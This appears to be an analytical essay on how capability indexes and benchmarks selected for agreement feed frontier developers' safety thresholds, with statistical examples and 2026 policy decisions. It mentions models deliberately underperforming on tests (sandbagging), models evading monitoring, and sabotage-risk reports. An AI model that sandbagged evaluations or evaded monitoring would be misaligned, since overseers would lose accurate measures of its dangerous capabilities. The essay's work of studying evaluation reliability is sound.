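Someone choosing a method now could pick constant percentage growth, cap it at 100%, and say that the result was predictable. But forecasters had no good reason to prefer that method in December 2025, because without the cap it predicts a score above 100%.

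The test also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) because they were increasingly running out, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it corrected 12 of Tier 4's 50 problems and removed seven, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the old version. The true limit was probably higher, because some of the errors may not have affected scoring.

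Digital Applied (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed similar. Comparing the old version's ranking with the consensus ranking would therefore have revealed few problems, even though its errors were large enough to make score forecasts inaccurate.

OpenAI's access to many of the problems is a less likely explanation for the rise, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that this model scored 38% overall. It solved 25% of the 28 problems available to OpenAI and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. Training on the available problems should have produced the opposite pattern.

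### The case for a single index

An index can still be more useful than the individual benchmarks it combines. It can cover a longer period than any single benchmark, and it allows comparisons between models that developers tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI also runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards. Both publish results even when a model scores poorly, which reduces the effect of developers reporting only their best scores.

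There is some evidence that the index predicts results on tests it wasn't built from. The 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did not include METR's time horizons. The researchers fit a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models with known horizons, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. Capability accounted for about 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). Using GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but with only about ten models.

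This is better evidence than the index's median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, which Epoch AI expected because the index is built from those benchmarks. But the models in the METR comparison differ widely in ability, which makes a high R² easier to get, and the researchers already had all the results. They also extended the ECI trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They had deliberately picked a difficult date, so the small error is encouraging.

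A harder test would be for Epoch AI to estimate a new benchmark's difficulty from the first few models' scores, then publish the index's predictions for the remaining models, including several close rivals, before anyone tests those models. If the predictions failed mainly on benchmarks that later dropped out of use, the index would be missing the uneven progress that forecasters most need to know about.

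## Can safety thresholds rest on benchmarks chosen for agreement?

Developers use test results to forecast progress and to decide how tightly to guard a model. A safety threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as filters on what users can ask or better protection against theft of the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers 12 companies, reports that most policies compare test results with such thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a single process for assessing the risks that the Californian and EU laws cover.

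The thresholds usually describe what someone could do with a model, without naming a benchmark score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Someone then has to decide which test results would show this, so the choice of tests can affect whether a model is judged to have reached the threshold.

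### How a test result triggers or rules out safeguards

OpenAI starts by running automated tests on every covered model before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. This guards against choosing a metric after seeing the results, although OpenAI still chooses the tests.

An internal advisory group then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. If no score reached its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action. A misleadingly low score could therefore end the inquiry, while a misleadingly high one would probably lead to more testing, which could expose the mistake.

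Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure. Google tests models against specific threats and sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, to warn if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may adjust the alert threshold. Recalibrating can be reasonable, but it also lets Google choose a new threshold after seeing the result. A model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk.

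Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. According to GovAI, the company's first policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards and committed it to pause if it couldn't put them in place. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to keep existing safeguards for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes reports that argue from all the evidence. Under this approach, no single badly chosen benchmark can decide the outcome, but outsiders have no fixed score to check the company's conclusion against.

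### Comparing a model with an earlier one

Full assessments are expensive, so all three companies use comparisons to decide when a model needs a new one.

| Developer | What it compares | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A fine-tuned, distilled or compressed model with a parent that was below the High threshold | Ordinarily no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability |
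| Google | A later version of a model with the last version that had a full assessment | A new full assessment if a material gain could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | A newly released model with all models whose risks it has analysed in public | A new public analysis if the model is significantly more capable |

Google makes the most direct use of general benchmarks. To check whether a later version of a model is much more capable, it considers the model's origin, size, types of input and performance on general capability benchmarks. A version fine-tuned to exploit software flaws might become much better at hacking while barely improving on those benchmarks. Short versions of Google's threat-specific tests would be more likely to reveal the change, but its framework says only that it "may" run them at this stage.

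The choice of reference model matters too. Suppose five updates in a row each raise a dangerous skill by a tenth of a standard deviation. A developer that compared each update with the one before would see five negligible changes. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, so by the fifth update it would see a gain of half a standard deviation.

### Why the right order can give the wrong level

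A ranking shows which model is ahead, whereas a threshold decision depends on whether a model has reached a set level. Suppose three models score 70%, 60% and 50% on one hacking test, and 45%, 35% and 25% on another. The order is identical, so Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho are both 1. If the developer requires stronger safeguards at 55%, two models need them according to the first test and none according to the second.

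The rebuilt ImageNet test set similarly lowered accuracy but barely changed the ranking. Scores also depend on the scaffold, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. To get the most out of a model, OpenAI tests it with the best scaffolds available and nearly all safety refusals removed, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in practice.

A test can also be useful for a threshold decision even if it ranks models in the wrong order. If the consensus favourite scores 90% and its closest rival 92%, an agreement filter might reject the test, but both models are far above the 55% line. Likewise, a saturated test can't rank the leaders, but it may still show that all of them have passed the threshold.

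### How often would a general index miss a dangerous model?

Instead of testing for a dangerous skill directly, a developer could predict it from a general index. Suppose the index has a correlation of r with the skill across many models, and predicts that a new model is d standard deviations below the threshold. If actual skill varies around the prediction in a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the error is √(1 − r²), and

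chance that the model is above the threshold = 1 − Φ(d / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for a model that the index places half a standard deviation below the threshold. The last column shows how far below the threshold the prediction would have to be for the chance to fall to 5%.

| Correlation between index and skill | Standard deviation of the error | Chance the model is above the threshold | Predicted distance needed for a 5% chance |
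|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 5% | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 13% | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 24% | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 28% | 1.42 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, one model in eight would be over the safety threshold. That figure is also optimistic for many skills, since the median correlation between the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index is 0.73.

The standard deviation in this calculation covers all the models in the sample. If they run from GPT-2 to the current frontier, half a standard deviation may be a large difference in skill. Suppose the leaders' index scores are a quarter as spread out as those of the full sample. With r = 0.9, the standard deviation of their predicted skill is then 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, roughly half the prediction error of 0.44. A developer could conclude from the index that all the leaders are much better hackers than GPT-2, but it would be a poor guide to which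 of them had crossed a threshold within their range.

Choosing benchmarks for agreement can make the prediction look better than it is. Suppose the true correlation between hacking skill and general ability is 0.7, and a developer tries two hacking tests. The first has models attack real software, and its scores correlate with hacking skill at 0.9. If its errors are unrelated to general ability, its scores correlate with the index at 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The second asks exam questions about computer security, and its scores correlate with the index at 0.9 because it mostly measures general knowledge.

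A rule that keeps only tests with a correlation of at least 0.8 with the index would drop the better hacking test and keep the exam. The developer would then see a correlation of 0.9 between the index and "hacking", and estimate the chance of a missed threshold at 13% when it's 24%. The developer couldn't detect the mistake from the remaining data, because the rule removed the test with the lower correlation.

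### When rivals' models lower the bar

Comparisons with competitors can also affect safeguards through arguments about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what rivals' models already create. Google notes that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk. Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument.

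These arguments depend on evidence that the rival's model is similarly dangerous, and a general ranking is weak evidence of that. If two models have the same score on an index that correlates at 0.9 with hacking skill, there is a 21% chance that the new model is at least half a standard deviation better at hacking than its rival. With a correlation of 0.7, the chance is 31%. A developer that relied on the consensus ranking could conclude that it was adding nothing new when its model was well ahead in the skill that mattered.

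### A threshold that depends on general progress

One of Anthropic's thresholds is defined partly by general capability. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in "aggregate capabilities" doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' worth of progress, at the previous pace, in one. The company compares the new pace with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

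Anthropic has also started to publish a pooled index, which uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that the index has appeared in the company's system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing, since Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Anthropic introduced its version in the tests it ran on Mythos Preview under its scaling policy. According to a profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

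The mix of benchmarks could decide whether such an index shows a doubling. Suppose the index is a simple average of 20 benchmarks, and automation triples the pace of progress on coding but leaves everything else unchanged. The average pace rises to 1.5 times the old one if five of the benchmarks test coding, and to 2.5 times if 15 do. If the developer starts with five coding tests but drops three because their results have diverged from the rest, the average pace across the remaining 17 benchmarks is only about 1.2 times the old one. An agreement filter would thus hide the uneven acceleration that the threshold is partly meant to catch. Since most of the benchmarks are internal, outsiders can't easily check the mix.

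### The dispute over a single measure

In late 2026, two leading developers publicly debated whether one general number could serve as a common limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Pachocki argued that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. They would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

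Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve of pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but objected that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's own index.

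| OpenAI models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. So even two broad measures of general ability can rank models differently, and here the difference has a known cause. Kaplan also argued that developers could very easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. He proposed tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research alongside loss.

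Pachocki had already acknowledged some of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses he named, including that the measure leaves out later training and that perplexity is far removed from tests people can act on. They add that developers could game the limit, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would be worse at predicting ordinary text but not much less useful. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, and would include it in a larger set of measures.

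### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Developers also need evidence that a model behaves well, and a high correlation with general capability is a warning sign in a benchmark meant to provide it. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks tracked general capabilities and training compute across dozens of chat models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities, so a developer could pass off ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to.

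Suppose a new model scores 80 on an honesty benchmark, up from its predecessor's 70, but models as capable as the new one typically score 79. Only one of the ten points could then come from work specifically on honesty, though the whole gain might look like safety progress. Ren and colleagues are interested in that one point, which they call differential progress. They also caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, since a test that measures nothing could have one too.

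Later results from Desai and colleagues are more mixed. Some safety benchmarks, such as BBQ, look partly like capability tests, while others seem to have little in common with any other benchmark. If makers validated a new safety benchmark by checking that the most capable models came first, they would favour the first kind, which *Safetywashing* warns about.

The warning doesn't apply directly to tests of dangerous skills. Hacking is a capability, so a good hacking test should have some correlation with general ability. The important measure for a threshold is how much of the skill the general index fails to predict.

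### The case for a general index

If dangerous skills mostly follow general ability, a general index can serve as an early warning. Developers can calculate it from results they already have, long before they could organise a laboratory study. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because it now releases models more often than it could examine each one in depth. It uses the slower, in-depth examinations to check that the automated tests are working.

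The calculation supports this use for models that are clearly weak. If an index with a correlation of 0.7 puts a model two standard deviations below the threshold, the model has only about a 0.3% chance of being above it. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance is far smaller. A developer could reasonably skip the expensive tests for such a model, unless it had trained the model for the dangerous skill. The 13% and 24% figures apply to models that the index puts near the threshold. For these, a direct test that reliably caught crossings would be worth running if the damage from missing one were more than about eight times the cost of the test at 13%, or about four times at 24%.

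Developers would also need to check the index on models that it clears. If they run expert studies only after the index raises an alarm, they never learn how many dangerous models it missed. They could give full assessments to a random selection of the cleared models, but they would need to assess many to establish that the index works. If 20 such models all turned out to be below the threshold, the results would still be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with up to about 14% of cleared models being above it.

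Expert studies also have weaknesses. They are slow and depend on the skill of the people involved, and red-teamers may not push a model as hard if they think it is second-rate. Models may also hold back on purpose during tests, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI says it will either find ways to overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Still, experts who try to get a working attack out of a model measure something much closer to the threshold than a general index does.

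### Two decisions from 2026

In August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said that because of the model's preliminary test results, it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. To count as Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general instruction. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

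OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra met the definition. The definition sets a level of capability and doesn't mention other models, so Astra would have met it whether it ranked first or fifth at hacking. OpenAI had also acted on the possibility that Astra met the definition before reaching that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company had changed several safety practices and was rewriting the framework itself. The rewrite could change the rules for later models, but OpenAI made the September decision under the existing ones.

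Anthropic faced a harder case in February, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore didn't rely on that judgement alone, and also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities.

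That promise uses a comparison between models to trigger more scrutiny, whereas OpenAI's rule for fine-tuned models uses one to exempt a model from scrutiny. If a general index overrates a new model, Anthropic writes an unnecessary report. The promise offers less protection against a model that looks no better than Opus 4.5 overall but is much better at sabotage, because a general comparison would give Anthropic no reason to write the report.
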